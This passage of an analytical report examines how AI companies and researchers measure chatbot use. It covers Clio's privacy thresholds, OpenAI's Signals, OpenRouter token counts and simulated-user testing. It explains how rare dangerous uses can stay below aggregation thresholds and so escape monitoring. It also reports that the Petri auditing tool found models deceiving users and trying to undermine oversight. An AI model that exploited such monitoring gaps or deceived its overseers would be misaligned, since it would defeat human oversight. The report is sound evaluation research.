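The researchers also measured how much private information remained at each stage. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw text could identify a person or a specific organisation or community. This fell to about 1.5% after Claude summarised the conversations, and none of the final cluster descriptions could identify anyone or any such group. A Claude model again made these judgements, and it had been right on 98% of 1,237 test examples.

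### How a dangerous use can disappear

Tamkin and colleagues do not give the minimum number of accounts or conversations a use needs to appear in the results. They also keep the number of clusters secret, because it could help people work out how much coordinated abuse would go unnoticed. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how common a use must be to appear.

Suppose a provider's threshold for publishing a cluster is at least 20 accounts and 100 conversations. In one week, people have 600 conversations about making a poison at home, and the system puts them all in one cluster. The cluster appears only if enough people took part and the provider analysed enough of the week's traffic.

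| Who had the 600 conversations | Share of traffic analysed | Conversations in the cluster | Accounts in the cluster | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 people | all of it | 600 | 12 | no |
| 400 people | all of it | 600 | 400 | yes |
| 400 people | 1% | about 6 | about 6 | no |

The 12 people do not appear even though the provider has analysed all their conversations. Even if they had 6,000 conversations instead of 600, their cluster would still have too few accounts to be reported.

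A handful of conversations might never form a cluster of their own. K-means puts every answer in some cluster, so six conversations about poison might join 900 ordinary ones about chemistry homework. Claude would name the cluster after seeing a random 50 of the 906 answers, and there is a 71% chance that none of the six would be among them. Even if one were, the name would probably still be about homework, because it is supposed to describe most of the cluster.

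Anthropic now also merges some clusters that are too small to publish separately. This keeps their conversations in the totals, but a merged cluster may put unrelated activities under a vague name.

Anthropic's threshold keeps any subject that enough people raise, unlike the toxicity filter on WildChat's open version, which removes offensive material however common it is. In a hypothetical example in its appendix, Anthropic treats a large cluster of users seeking advice on cheating on their partners as a research result, not a breach of privacy. Common kinds of distress should therefore pass the threshold. Coverage is worst for things that very few people do, including some of the most dangerous.

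The threshold also applies where two clusters overlap. A provider could publish one total for crisis conversations and another for conversations in Georgian, but withhold the number of crisis conversations in Georgian because too few people had them. A safety researcher could not then learn from these totals whether the assistant handles crises worse in less common languages.

Readers can sometimes work out a withheld number. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium, so the one remaining conversation must show high frustration. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy breach unless the result reveals something about an identifiable person or group.

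### The enforcement version

Anthropic also uses the system to find people who break its rules. For this use, the system has no aggregation threshold or final privacy check, and staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised employees can see these results.

Tamkin and colleagues report that the system found a large cluster of requests for search-engine keywords on the same topic, spread across many accounts. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff found that the accounts were working together and removed them. Another cluster contained sexually explicit role-play from many accounts that all used the same complex prompt. A person reviews the conversations before Anthropic bans anyone because of a cluster.

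Even without a threshold, the system would still look for patterns across many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. Anthropic's separate classifiers for harmful conversations could flag the 12 people in the example whether or not they formed a cluster.

The system can also help find the classifiers' mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate 500,000 conversations for how concerning they were, then compared the average rating in each cluster with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and with the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit text. In a cluster of role-play on sensitive themes, they flagged only 31% of conversations.

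Anthropic can therefore know about uses that never appear in its public figures. If a published dataset has no cluster about poisons, outsiders can't conclude that nobody asked about them or that the company failed to notice.

### The 2026 pilot with outside researchers

Normally Anthropic also decides which questions to study with the system. In February 2026, it began working with three outside groups that designed their own studies: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic believes these were the first public, independent studies of an AI company's usage data by external researchers.

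Stanford and Oxford each received results from about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations. METR's results came from about 250,000 conversations with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, all with consumers who had agreed to let the company use their data to improve its models. The conversations took place in April and May 2026. As in 2024, the samples excluded business customers.

The researchers wrote the questions, and Anthropic ran the system on its own servers. The researchers received cluster names, descriptions and totals, but never saw any conversations. By agreement, Anthropic could review the work only for user privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. It could not block a finding for being embarrassing, but its staff made the final decision about which results to share. They also asked for some corrections to how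 the researchers described the system.

Anthropic's staff read every cluster description before passing it on. They kept most descriptions of misuse but altered or removed those that explained how users had got around Claude's safeguards.

| Research group | Clusters altered or removed | Share of conversations in those clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
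| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

In its post about the pilot, Anthropic summarises this as less than 5% of categories and conversations in each study. According to the appendix, the percentages cover only questions with open-ended answers, and those for Oxford leave out one question that Anthropic removed completely because its wording had probably produced misleading descriptions. The percentages also cover only the clusters that staff reviewed, so they exclude whatever the aggregation threshold had already removed.

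Because these deletions target descriptions of successful ways around Claude's safeguards, they would matter little to someone studying what kinds of work people bring to Claude but much more to someone studying how the safeguards fail. Anthropic told each group which clusters it had changed and why, so the researchers at least knew where something was missing.

In early results, the Stanford group found that in over half of conversations, people delegated consequential work to Claude, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves. In nearly three quarters of conversations, people set the direction while Claude assisted.

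The Oxford group found that users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm, and to push back when it refused or disagreed. Claude judged both the users' feelings and its own behaviour. If it tends to read a conversation as friendly or tense overall, it could label both to match and make the link look stronger than it is. Anthropic's accuracy checks did not cover these kinds of judgement.

METR asked Claude to estimate how long tasks would have taken without AI. It tested such estimates against data from outside the logs, the known completion times from an earlier study of software developers, and found that the two were correlated. METR's preliminary results also suggest that newer models save users more time.

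Each study used a single random sample from a short period, so none of the groups could follow people over time, which researchers can do with the donated histories in InVivoGPT.

Anthropic also asked privacy researchers at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the results. With two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits, they did not identify anyone, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project because the description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster. This will protect users better, but future datasets will leave out more of the rare uses.

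### Why questions that worked on WildChat misled on Claude

The wording of a question can change the results a lot, because Claude has to interpret the question for every conversation. Anthropic's researchers revise their questions many times over several weeks. The outside groups couldn't do this on Claude traffic, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review.

Anthropic tested its questions on WildChat instead, where it could compare Claude's answers with the conversations. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude traffic. Anthropic attributes this to people using WildChat more for casual and creative purposes.

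This can happen when a question suits most of the conversations in one source but few in the other. Suppose a researcher asks what mood the user wants to create. The question suits the many stories in WildChat, but it has no sensible answer when someone on Claude.ai wants to fix a spreadsheet formula. Claude will still give an answer, perhaps "calm and businesslike", and thousands of similar answers could then form a large category of people labelled as wanting that mood.

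Anthropic gives a similar example, in which a question about users' attitudes to running leads Claude to label someone asking for book recommendations as disliking running. Questions about harm have the same problem. If researchers ask what Claude did wrong without allowing "nothing" as an answer, it will report a fault in every conversation, and the results will greatly overstate how often things go wrong.

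The naming step can exaggerate further. Anthropic designed the tool to find problems, so the naming instructions slightly favour names that clearly describe harmful behaviour. Ordinary legal guidance may become "uncredentialed legal advice", and a correct answer without caveats may become "overconfidence". Published clusters can therefore make common, minor problems look worse than they are, and the threshold hides rare and serious ones.

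A researcher with access to the conversations could have caught these errors by reading a few dozen from each suspicious category. But the outside groups in the pilot had no access, and Anthropic says its own employees don't see the conversations either when they use the tool for research. The restriction is a privacy rule rather than a technical limit, and staff did read real conversations for the accuracy checks in 2024. A similar check on a small sample for each outside group's questions would probably have exposed the worst categories.

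Anthropic recommends giving Claude a "nothing notable" option, and using questions with fixed answers to measure prevalence. It advises against using the size of an open-ended cluster to measure how common something is. Two runs on the same data will produce different clusters, and one topic may be split across several of them. Each conversation also goes into only one cluster per question, although about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover more than one topic. Someone who asks for help with an essay and then mentions that they have stopped eating could be counted only under essays.

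### The AI Observatory and the work filter

Outsiders chose the questions in the pilot, but Anthropic still supplied all the answers. Anka Reuel, a computer scientist at Stanford, objects to company reports in general for the same reason: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Guo's MIT Technology Review article *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* describes the alternative that Reuel and Shayne Longpre built with colleagues at several institutions. Their AI Observatory, which appeared in August 2026, combines 24,521 conversations from seven existing datasets. About 5,000 people had these conversations with 52 models between 2023 and 2025.

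MINT Research's *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026) lists the seven datasets as WildChat, ShareGPT, AI Archive, Grok shared chats, LMSYS-Chat-1M, Chatbot Arena and data from the National Internet Observatory. Most of them have the selection biases of free chatbots, shared links or model-testing sites, and combining them does not cancel those biases. The overall percentages also depend on how many conversations come from each dataset, which may not match how many people use each product.

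Guo reports that all the users consented, though some people who shared Grok chats did not know that search engines could find them.

The Observatory's researchers also found that the filter Anthropic uses to select work-related conversations would drop 48% of their collection. The dropped data has a higher share of sexual, hateful and health-related content than the rest, so a safety researcher who used only the remaining conversations would see less of the material that most needs checking.

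If a model failed in 1% of the conversations the filter keeps and 3% of those it drops, its failure rate in the filtered data would be about half the true rate.

The 48% applies to the Observatory's own collection, not Claude's traffic. Many of its sources attract people who want fiction, sexual role-play or a way to test a chatbot, so the same filter would probably remove a different share of Claude conversations. The figure shows that the filter can make a large difference, but not how much it changed Anthropic's published results.

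Such a filter makes sense in a report about work. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues set out to match more than four million Claude.ai conversations to the tasks and occupations in a US Department of Labor database. Many personal conversations don't fit any of them. Without a filter, a system that must choose an occupation for every conversation might count someone worrying about their own rash as doing a doctor's job. The forced answers in the pilot had the same problem, and removing conversations that the question doesn't fit makes the results more accurate.

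Readers could mistake those results for a description of everything people do with Claude. A company can make this less likely, even in a report about work, by stating what share of conversations the filter removed and what those conversations were about.

A filter for work would leave out even more conversations in some countries. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, analysed donated ChatGPT histories from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Personal use made up 55–64% of conversations, depending on the country, and coursework was about as common as work.

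Gupta and colleagues, who studied fiction in WildChat, object that recent reports by two AI companies did not mention erotic or pornographic content. The 2024 paper on Clio does discuss sexual content in its section on enforcement, where it gives the share of conversations that classifiers flagged within particular clusters. Those shares show how well the classifiers worked, but not how much of Claude's traffic was sexual.

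The Observatory can help show what a company's categories leave out, and other researchers can inspect its sources. It is much weaker as a check on the company's percentages. If it found twice the share of health conversations that Anthropic reports, the cause could be Anthropic's method or differences between the people in the two samples. The Observatory's roughly 5,000 users are also not a random sample, and there are too few of them to measure rare behaviour.

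## Usage counts from ChatGPT and OpenRouter

Like Anthropic, OpenAI publishes totals from its logs and keeps the conversations private. Its best-known figures come from *How People Use ChatGPT*, a September 2025 working paper by Chatterji and colleagues. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's later study of donated histories has the same title. In its summary of the working paper, Harvard's HBS AI Institute puts the sample at about 1.1 million conversations, none of which the researchers read.

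The most quoted result is that personal use grew from 53% of ChatGPT messages in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Work use also grew. According to The Decoder's *New data from OpenAI and Anthropic show how people actually use ChatGPT*, daily messages grew from 451 million to 2.6 billion over the same year, which means work messages rose from about 210 million to about 700 million a day. Their share fell because personal messages grew eightfold. These figures leave out people who use ChatGPT through an employer's account.

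### Whose messages are missing

The paper covered only logged-in adults on the Free, Plus and Pro plans. OpenAI Signals, which has continued the count since February 2026, has similar exclusions. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* also mentions deleted conversations.

| Left out | What this may hide |
|---|---|
| Users who say they are under 18 | Harm to children, and how the model treats them |
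| Logged-out users | Questions that people don't want tied to an account |
| Deleted conversations | Abuse, sexuality, illness and other subjects people may want to hide |
| Deactivated or banned accounts | Fraud, malware and other misuse |
| Users who opted out of training | Confidential work and sensitive personal matters |
| Business and education accounts | Mistakes at work, and use by schools and universities |
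| API traffic (requests from other companies' software) | Automated use, and conversations in apps built on OpenAI's models |

Some of these people may have no sensitive conversations. A programmer, for example, might opt out of training on principle. OpenAI does not publish a comparison of the excluded conversations with the rest, so outsiders can't correct for the difference.

Excluding banned accounts from the sample makes misuse look rarer as enforcement improves. Suppose one account in 1,000 attempts fraud. If OpenAI bans 80% of these accounts before drawing its sample, the rest make up about 0.02% of the remaining accounts. If it later bans 90%, the share drops to about 0.01%. Fraud would seem to have halved, although just as many people were attempting it.

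### Teenagers

The missing teenagers are a large group. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025. It found that 64% used chatbots, including about three in ten who used them daily. About 12% had turned to a chatbot for emotional support or advice, which is nearly one in five of those who used chatbots.

ChatGPT was the most popular chatbot among the teenagers in Pew's data, with 59% using it, Scientific American reports. Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) found that only 44% of American adults said in February 2026 that they ever used it. OpenAI's figures therefore leave out an age group that, at least in the United States, is more likely than adults to use ChatGPT.

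A newer survey of 1,211 young Americans, Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), also covers younger children. It found that 77% of teenagers and nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds had used AI in their free time. Pew asked a different question, so comparing the two surveys doesn't show how much use has grown.

The most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13, so many of these younger children have probably given a false age or borrowed someone's account. OpenAI's filter relies on the age users declare, so a ten-year-old who claims to be 20 would count as an adult. The data can therefore include some children while leaving out most teenagers who gave their real age.

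News reports can also make it unclear what teenagers use chatbots for. Chatterjee (2026), in *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support*, reported that four out of five teens used chatbots for those two purposes. Pew asked about each purpose separately and found that 54% of teens used chatbots for schoolwork and 12% for emotional support.

### From a message to a published percentage

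Suppose a 34-year-old woman with a Plus account pastes in a draft and writes, "My ex keeps turning up at my office. Rewrite this complaint to HR." She has not opted out of training and does not delete the chat, so her message passes all the filters.

OpenAI's Signals uses a sample of 100,000 messages a month. People were sending about 75 billion a month in mid-2025, and at that volume a message would have about a one in 750,000 chance of being sampled.

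If OpenAI samples her message, software removes identifying details and separates the text from her account. A language model, GPT-5 mini, then processes the message with up to ten earlier ones from the conversation, each cut off at 5,000 characters. It labels the message as work or non-work, as asking, doing or expressing, and by the topic that fits best. "Doing" means requesting a piece of output, and "expressing" means wanting neither information nor a task done.

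OpenAI's data dictionary for the first release of Signals includes the instructions for this step, which are the same as in the 2025 paper. They list "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of a work message, so her message would probably be classified as work, as doing, and as editing text. OpenAI then merges 24 detailed topics into seven broad ones, and hers becomes part of "Writing". The published table would not indicate that a former partner is following someone.

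The broad topics also group together uses that a safety researcher would want to separate. As in the Australian WildChat conversations, a rise in "Self-expression" could mean more personal reflection or just more role-play. "Practical Guidance" includes health advice, tutoring and how-to questions. None of the 24 detailed topics is specifically about self-harm, violence or fraud, though OpenAI has released separate figures on relationship and crisis conversations.

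Before publication, OpenAI adds random noise to the counts, using a method called differential privacy. The noise limits how much any one message can affect the results. If D and D′ are two datasets that differ by one message, then for any set of possible results S:

P(result from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′ is in S) + δ

OpenAI sets ε to 2, so one message can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most about 7.4, plus a very small allowance δ. The guarantee applies to each message separately, so it is weaker for someone who sent hundreds of messages.

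The noise should matter little for a topic with thousands of sampled messages. Small samples and rounding are bigger obstacles to measuring rare behaviour. A behaviour that occurs in one message in 10,000 would appear about ten times in a month's sample. OpenAI also rounds shares to a tenth of a percentage point, so the behaviour's share would appear as zero even if it had its own row in the table.

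### How far to trust the labels

The researchers couldn't read ChatGPT messages, so they checked the classifier by comparing its labels with human labels on public WildChat conversations. The Decoder reports high accuracy for the main categories, such as work versus non-work and what the user wanted.

That is good evidence for those broad labels on WildChat but weaker evidence for ChatGPT, since Anthropic found that some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude traffic. Errors also distort small categories much more than large ones, because false positives can easily outnumber correct labels in a small category.

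The 2025 paper sampled conversations and took one message from each, while Signals samples messages directly, so long conversations count for more. OpenAI says this change caused some differences in the reported shares, so researchers should not combine the two sets of figures into one trend.

For its results on jobs, the 2025 paper used a data clean room, a secure system where researchers can run calculations across two datasets without seeing any individual's records. The researchers linked ChatGPT use to employment data from public sources and received only group totals. They found that graduates and people in well-paid professions were more likely to use ChatGPT for work. However, a consultant with an online CV is easier to match than a cleaner without one, and neither appears if they use ChatGPT only through an employer's account.

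### What Signals covers now

The October 2026 update of OpenAI's Signals covers July 2024 to September 2026. It includes the Free, Plus and Pro plans and Go, a low-cost plan. It leaves out enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, and OpenAI warns that the data probably under-represents business and technical use.

This gap can also distort trends. If a company buys ChatGPT for its staff and they stop using personal accounts for work, their work messages disappear from Signals even if they use ChatGPT more than before. Such switches are probably common, since weekly messages in ChatGPT Enterprise grew about eightfold in the year before OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI 2025* (2025). They don't explain all of the earlier fall in the work share, because the 2025 paper found that existing users had changed their habits.

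### OpenRouter's 100 trillion tokens

OpenRouter handles much of the kind of traffic that Signals leaves out. Its customers include developers, some of whom build apps for other people. Aubakirova and colleagues analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of this traffic. They had access only to metadata, such as the model, the number of tokens and whether the model called a tool, and not to prompts or replies.

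The study used labels that OpenRouter had already made to find out what people were doing. OpenRouter ran Google's text classifier on about 0.25% of prompts and replies, from customers who had agreed to this in exchange for lower prices. It then grouped Google's categories into broader ones such as programming, role-play and health.

The classifier reads at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, or about 250 tokens of English. By late 2025, the average prompt had more than 6,000 tokens, and coding prompts often had more than 20,000. The classifier therefore read about 4% of an average prompt and about 1% of a long coding prompt.

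The opening is also often the least personal part, because developers tend to put an app's standing instructions there. In a companion app, these might describe the character the model should play. If the user wrote much further down that they wanted to die, the classifier would still receive only the role-play instructions.

In OpenRouter's broad role-play category, nearly 60% of tokens fall under role-playing games and another 15.4% are adult content. Role-play made up more than half of the tokens processed by open-weight models, which handled about a third of all OpenRouter tokens by late 2025. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that people choose these models for fiction because the models have fewer content filters. OpenRouter also makes it easy to switch to one if another model refuses.

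Programming is prominent because many customers are developers and because coding tools send large amounts of existing code with each request. Its share appears to have grown steeply during 2025, but the starting figure of 11% is uncertain because, according to Aubakirova and colleagues, consistent labels were available only from May 2025.

The OpenRouter study calls the platform a "representative cross-section" of how developers and end-users use language models, but its limitations section says the data don't cover enterprise use or models that people run on their own computers. English accounts for 83% of the tokens, whereas most adult ChatGPT users write mainly in another language. A single promotion can also change the mix of uses. Programming often made up more than 80% of the tokens for xAI's models until late November 2025, when free access through some consumer apps seems to have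 brought in many other users. The study is best read as a description of OpenRouter's customers in 2025.

### Why token counts favour long sessions

A chat model usually needs the earlier conversation each time it replies, so an app sends it again with every new message. If each exchange adds t tokens, the request for exchange k involves about k × t tokens. Over n exchanges, the total is:

t × (1 + 2 + … + n) = t × n(n + 1)/2

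With 200 tokens per exchange, a conversation of 10 exchanges uses about 11,000 tokens, while one of 100 exchanges uses about a million, 92 times as many. Counting tokens therefore gives extra weight to role-play that continues for hours.

Agents add still more tokens, because they may make dozens of requests for a single task and send files and earlier results with each one. Suppose a coding agent makes 50 requests of 20,000 tokens each, for a total of one million, and a person in distress has 20 exchanges of 150 tokens each with a chatbot. Because each request resends the earlier exchanges, the conversation totals about 31,500 tokens. Each is one session, but the conversation makes up only about 3% of the combined tokens.

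OpenRouter counts both input and output tokens. By late 2025, an average request had more than 6,000 input tokens and about 400 output tokens, so the study mostly measures text that people and software sent to the models. OpenAI's figures for Codex count only output tokens, so researchers can't compare the two directly.

### Business and agentic use outside consumer chat

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest detailed figures on agentic use, in which a model carries out multi-step tasks with tools. It compares Codex with ChatGPT in three groups over 28-day periods ending in June 2026.

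| Group | Active users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Individual plans | under 1% | 16.5% |
| Business and Enterprise plans | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | almost all | 99.8% |

On individual plans, the average Codex user generated at least 20 times as many output tokens in Codex as the average active user generated in ChatGPT. Agents would therefore look like a small part of consumer use in a count of people but a large part in a count of tokens. On business plans, Codex produced most of the output, although fewer than one in five users had tried it.

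OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* gives a similar figure for enterprise customers, with Codex generating 64% of output tokens in June 2026. It also shows that companies use the two products for different work. Writing is still the most common use of ChatGPT, while coding and running systems or agents make up nearly 75% of agentic messages. A safety test based only on business use of ChatGPT would therefore contain too few cases in which a model edits files or runs commands.

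Agentic use is also changing too fast for an old sample to represent it. The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold. Such a task may start with one message but involve hundreds of actions, any of which could go wrong.

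Consumer data still includes some agentic use even when Codex is left out. In one week of June 2026, the model used a tool in 21.9% of ChatGPT turns and 60.3% of Codex turns. Some of these tool uses were simple web searches, so tool use is only a rough sign that a model is acting as an agent. Labels such as "doing" and "Writing" describe the user's request, so they don't show what the model did with its tools.

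These figures compare Codex with ChatGPT within one group of customers at a time and leave out the API, so none of them gives the share of all OpenAI traffic that comes from businesses or agents. API use has also grown quickly. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Report Shows Soaring Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) reports that the average organisation's use of reasoning tokens, which models generate while working through a problem, rose 320-fold in a year.

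Anthropic has published more about its API. For a 2025 report, it analysed a million API transcripts from that August and a million Claude.ai conversations. The Decoder reports that most companies using the API let Claude complete whole tasks with little human oversight. When Claude works this way, there may be no user to notice a bad answer, complain about it or share it online.

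## Synthetic personas and simulated users

Simulated users are language models that write the user's side of a conversation. Researchers can run them with any new model, whereas totals from a company's logs cover only past conversations, with models the company may since have replaced. No real person's privacy is at stake, but someone has to decide who the simulated users are and what goals to give them.

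Researchers can describe a person and ask an ordinary assistant model to play that person. They can also train a model on real users' messages, or have an auditing model invent whole situations from a short instruction.

### Personas and who writes them

A persona is a written description of an invented person, such as a 52-year-old nurse who has stopped sleeping and thinks her phone is sending her messages. The researcher gives this description to a model, tells it to write as that person, and passes messages between the model and the assistant being tested until one side ends the conversation or it reaches a set length.

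A test with simulated users covers only the kinds of people on its list of personas. Some researchers build the list as a grid of traits. SIM-VAIL, an audit of nine chatbots, made 30 profiles by combining five psychological vulnerabilities with six conversational intents, according to *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* in Becker's Behavioral Health. Its 810 conversations work out to three for each pairing of chatbot and profile, so obsessive-compulsive disorder gets as many conversations as depression, regardless of how many real users have each condition.

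A grid of 30 is manageable by hand. For thousands of personas, researchers often have a language model write the descriptions, and Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested what that does to the population. They started with 1,000 people per US state, drawn from census data so that age, sex, race and state occurred in realistic combinations. They compared four kinds of persona, each with more text from the model:

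- the census details alone
- the same details plus measurable facts such as income and occupation, in the census's own categories
- all of that plus subjective traits such as political affiliation and leisure preferences
- a free-form description that the model wrote around the census details

Li and colleagues had six openly available models generate about a million personas, then had models answer survey questions as those personas, including how they would vote in the 2024 presidential election. Personas based only on census data came closest to the real result. As the models wrote more of each persona, the simulated electorate moved left. With the free-form descriptions from Llama 3.1 70B, every state voted Democratic, whereas Donald Trump won 31 states in the real election.

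The same drift appeared for 2016 and 2020, although the models had probably seen those results in training. It also appeared when one model wrote the personas and another answered as them. The census-only personas did better with the same model answering, so much of the error must come from the added text. Li and colleagues tried several prompts that asked for neutrality, but these prompts made little difference.

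Outside politics, personas with more model-written detail preferred an expensive, environmentally friendly car to a cheap one, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no answers from real people to compare with these preferences. They also found that the descriptions became more positive in tone as the models added detail.

These are survey answers, so the size of the skew doesn't carry over to what simulated users would ask an assistant. But a cheerful bias is a problem for a safety test, because a model asked for 500 varied users may well write mostly reasonable people and very few who are drunk, spiteful or barely able to write.

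### Training a model on real users' messages

Asking an assistant to act as a user goes against its training, which rewards complete and well-organised answers. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) instead trained models to write as users do.

UserLM-8b and a smaller model learned to simulate users from English conversations in WildChat. GPT-4o wrote a short summary of what the user wanted in each conversation, leaving out the details. The models learned to predict each user message from this summary and the conversation so far, and to produce a special marker that ends the conversation after the assistant's last reply. About 344,000 conversations gave just over a million training examples. UserLM-8b started from a version of Llama 3 without assistant training, because starting from the assistant version gave worse results.

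To measure the fit, Naous and colleagues used perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁))

N is the number of tokens in the real users' messages, and P is the probability the model gave each token before seeing it. A perplexity of 7 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between seven equally likely tokens. On PRISM, a separate collection of 8,011 conversations, UserLM-8b scored 7.4 when it had the summaries. The best of the untrained or differently trained alternatives scored 20.8.

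With a trained user model, the researcher still chooses what the simulated user wants, but how the user words requests, how patient they are and when they give up depend on the people in the training data. UserLM-8b was trained on WildChat, so it writes like someone who found a free chatbot on Hugging Face in 2023 or early 2024. It has had little chance to learn from people who would have left when they saw WildChat's consent notice.

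### Petri, an auditor that invents the situation

Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, simulates the user's surroundings as well as the user. The person running it writes a seed instruction, such as one to test whether a model will hide an accounting error from its employer. An auditor model turns this into a scenario and starts talking to the target, the model under test. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript for worrying behaviour.

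According to Anthropic, the auditor can send messages, write the target's standing instructions, create imaginary tools and make up the tools' results. In the accounting example, the auditor could invent a company, a ledger and an email system, and the target would work with them as if they were real. This lets Petri cover some agentic use, which chat logs mostly lack. The auditor can also write the opening words of the target's reply, or roll the conversation back and try something else.

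Petri's first release included results from testing 14 leading models with 111 seed instructions. Anthropic reported cases of deception, attempts to undermine oversight, whistleblowing and cooperation with human misuse. It has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs develops the current version, *Inspect Petri*, with a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. This version has more than 170 built-in seed instructions.

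The seeds reflect what worried the people who wrote them. They are a sensible place to look for faults, and Petri's ranking of models can resemble one based on WildChat, but the percentage of bad transcripts doesn't directly measure how often ordinary users see bad behavior. That percentage also depends on the auditor's persistence. If a target gives in on 5% of independent attempts and the auditor rolls back and tries ten times, the auditor will succeed at least once in about 40% of runs. Only a few real users are that persistent.

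### How assistants behave when they play users

Naous and colleagues compared UserLM-8b with assistant models told to act like users, including by spreading information over several messages and making occasional typos. The instructions didn't help much.

| | Real users | UserLM-8b | GPT-4o playing a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across opening messages | 94% | 95% | 74% |
| AI-text detector's average confidence that a person wrote the message | 90% | 80% | 3% |
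| Stayed in the role of user | not measured | 94% | 39% |
| Kept to the original aim when offered something else | not measured | 95% | 71% |

In the test of staying in role, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it didn't know and asked for help. GPT-4o, playing the user who needed the answer, gave one about 61% of the time. Assistants prompted to play users also rarely ended conversations. Larger assistants were not reliably better at any of this. GPT-4o beat the smaller GPT-4o-mini on only two of six measures. Naous and colleagues did not test the much stronger assistants of 2026, which may play users better.

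In a safety test, these habits could make an assistant look safer than it is. A cooperative simulated user given a helpline number may thank the assistant and agree to call. A real person might ignore the number, change the subject and return to the original request an hour later.

Naous and colleagues also had simulated users bring maths and programming problems to GPT-4o. It solved 74.6% of them when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. They consider the lower figure more realistic, which is plausible, but the experiment had no real people working on the same problems. UserLM-8b passed on about 76% of the necessary information, compared with 85% for the GPT-4o user, and it often added demands to the original problem, such as a ban on certain built-in functions. Some real users do this too, and whether 57.4% is about right or too low depends on how often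 they do it.

Even a perfect imitation of users' messages would leave out what users think but don't type. In *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues), 1,058 people recorded why they sent their prompts and how they reacted to the replies. Leading models had difficulty inferring these thoughts from the conversation, but a model given the thoughts was better at predicting what users did next. A user who is frightened by a reply but carries on politely would be hard to simulate from a chat log.

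### User models take after their training data

Developers can train user models on any large chat log, and Suh and Chang tested how much the choice matters. Their classifier could tell LMSYS conversations from WildChat conversations. They also tested it on seven collections at once: the two WildChat releases, LMSYS-Chat-1M, the 2025 Arena data, ShareChat, ShareGPT and HH-RLHF. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic had crowdworkers ask models for help or try to provoke harmful answers.

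The classifier used only the users' text, with 50,000 English conversations from each of seven collections. It identified the right collection 53.3% of the time, compared with 14.3% for random guessing. It was most accurate on HH-RLHF, at 86.0%. It was least accurate on the larger WildChat release, at 25.7%, mostly because it confused that release with the first WildChat release.

Most of the information that distinguishes one collection of conversations from another is in the user's first message. In a test of identifying which of three collections a conversation came from, accuracy was 72.5% with all of the user's messages and 68.8% with only the first. With only the number of turns and words, accuracy was 38.8%, barely better than a one-in-three guess.

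The usual categories don't explain the differences either. Even when conversations were matched on topic, the function of the request, the type of follow-up and length, the classifier could still tell any two of LMSYS, WildChat and ShareGPT apart with 74.9% to 83.2% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. Matching on the classifier's scores, by contrast, cut the difference in function between LMSYS and ShareGPT from 13 percentage points to 1.6, close to the 1.3 that separates two random halves of one collection. The classifier had evidently picked up most of what the function labels describe, along with much that they miss.

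Some categories differ widely between datasets. Adult or illicit content appeared in 10.4% of LMSYS conversations, 4.6% of WildChat's and 1.8% of ShareGPT's. Filtering probably accounts for part of this, because LMSYS kept its unsafe conversations, while Suh and Chang used the filtered, open version of WildChat and a cleaned copy of ShareGPT. A user model trained on ShareGPT is therefore trained on about a sixth as many such conversations per thousand as one trained on LMSYS.

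Suh and Chang then trained a user model on each collection, following the recipe of Naous and colleagues. They gave pairs of these models identical goals, taken from a third collection, and had them talk to the same assistant. A classifier trained only on real conversations still identified each user model's collection with 59% to 75% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, so the simulated users had kept some characteristics of the real ones.

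This changes test results. Two assistants each attempted 100 school maths problems five times with each of the seven user models.

| User model trained on | Solved by Qwen2.5-14B | Solved by Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat, first release | 9.6% | 10.0% |
| HH-RLHF | 12.6% | 9.8% |
| Arena, 2025 | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| WildChat, larger release | 16.2% | 13.8% |
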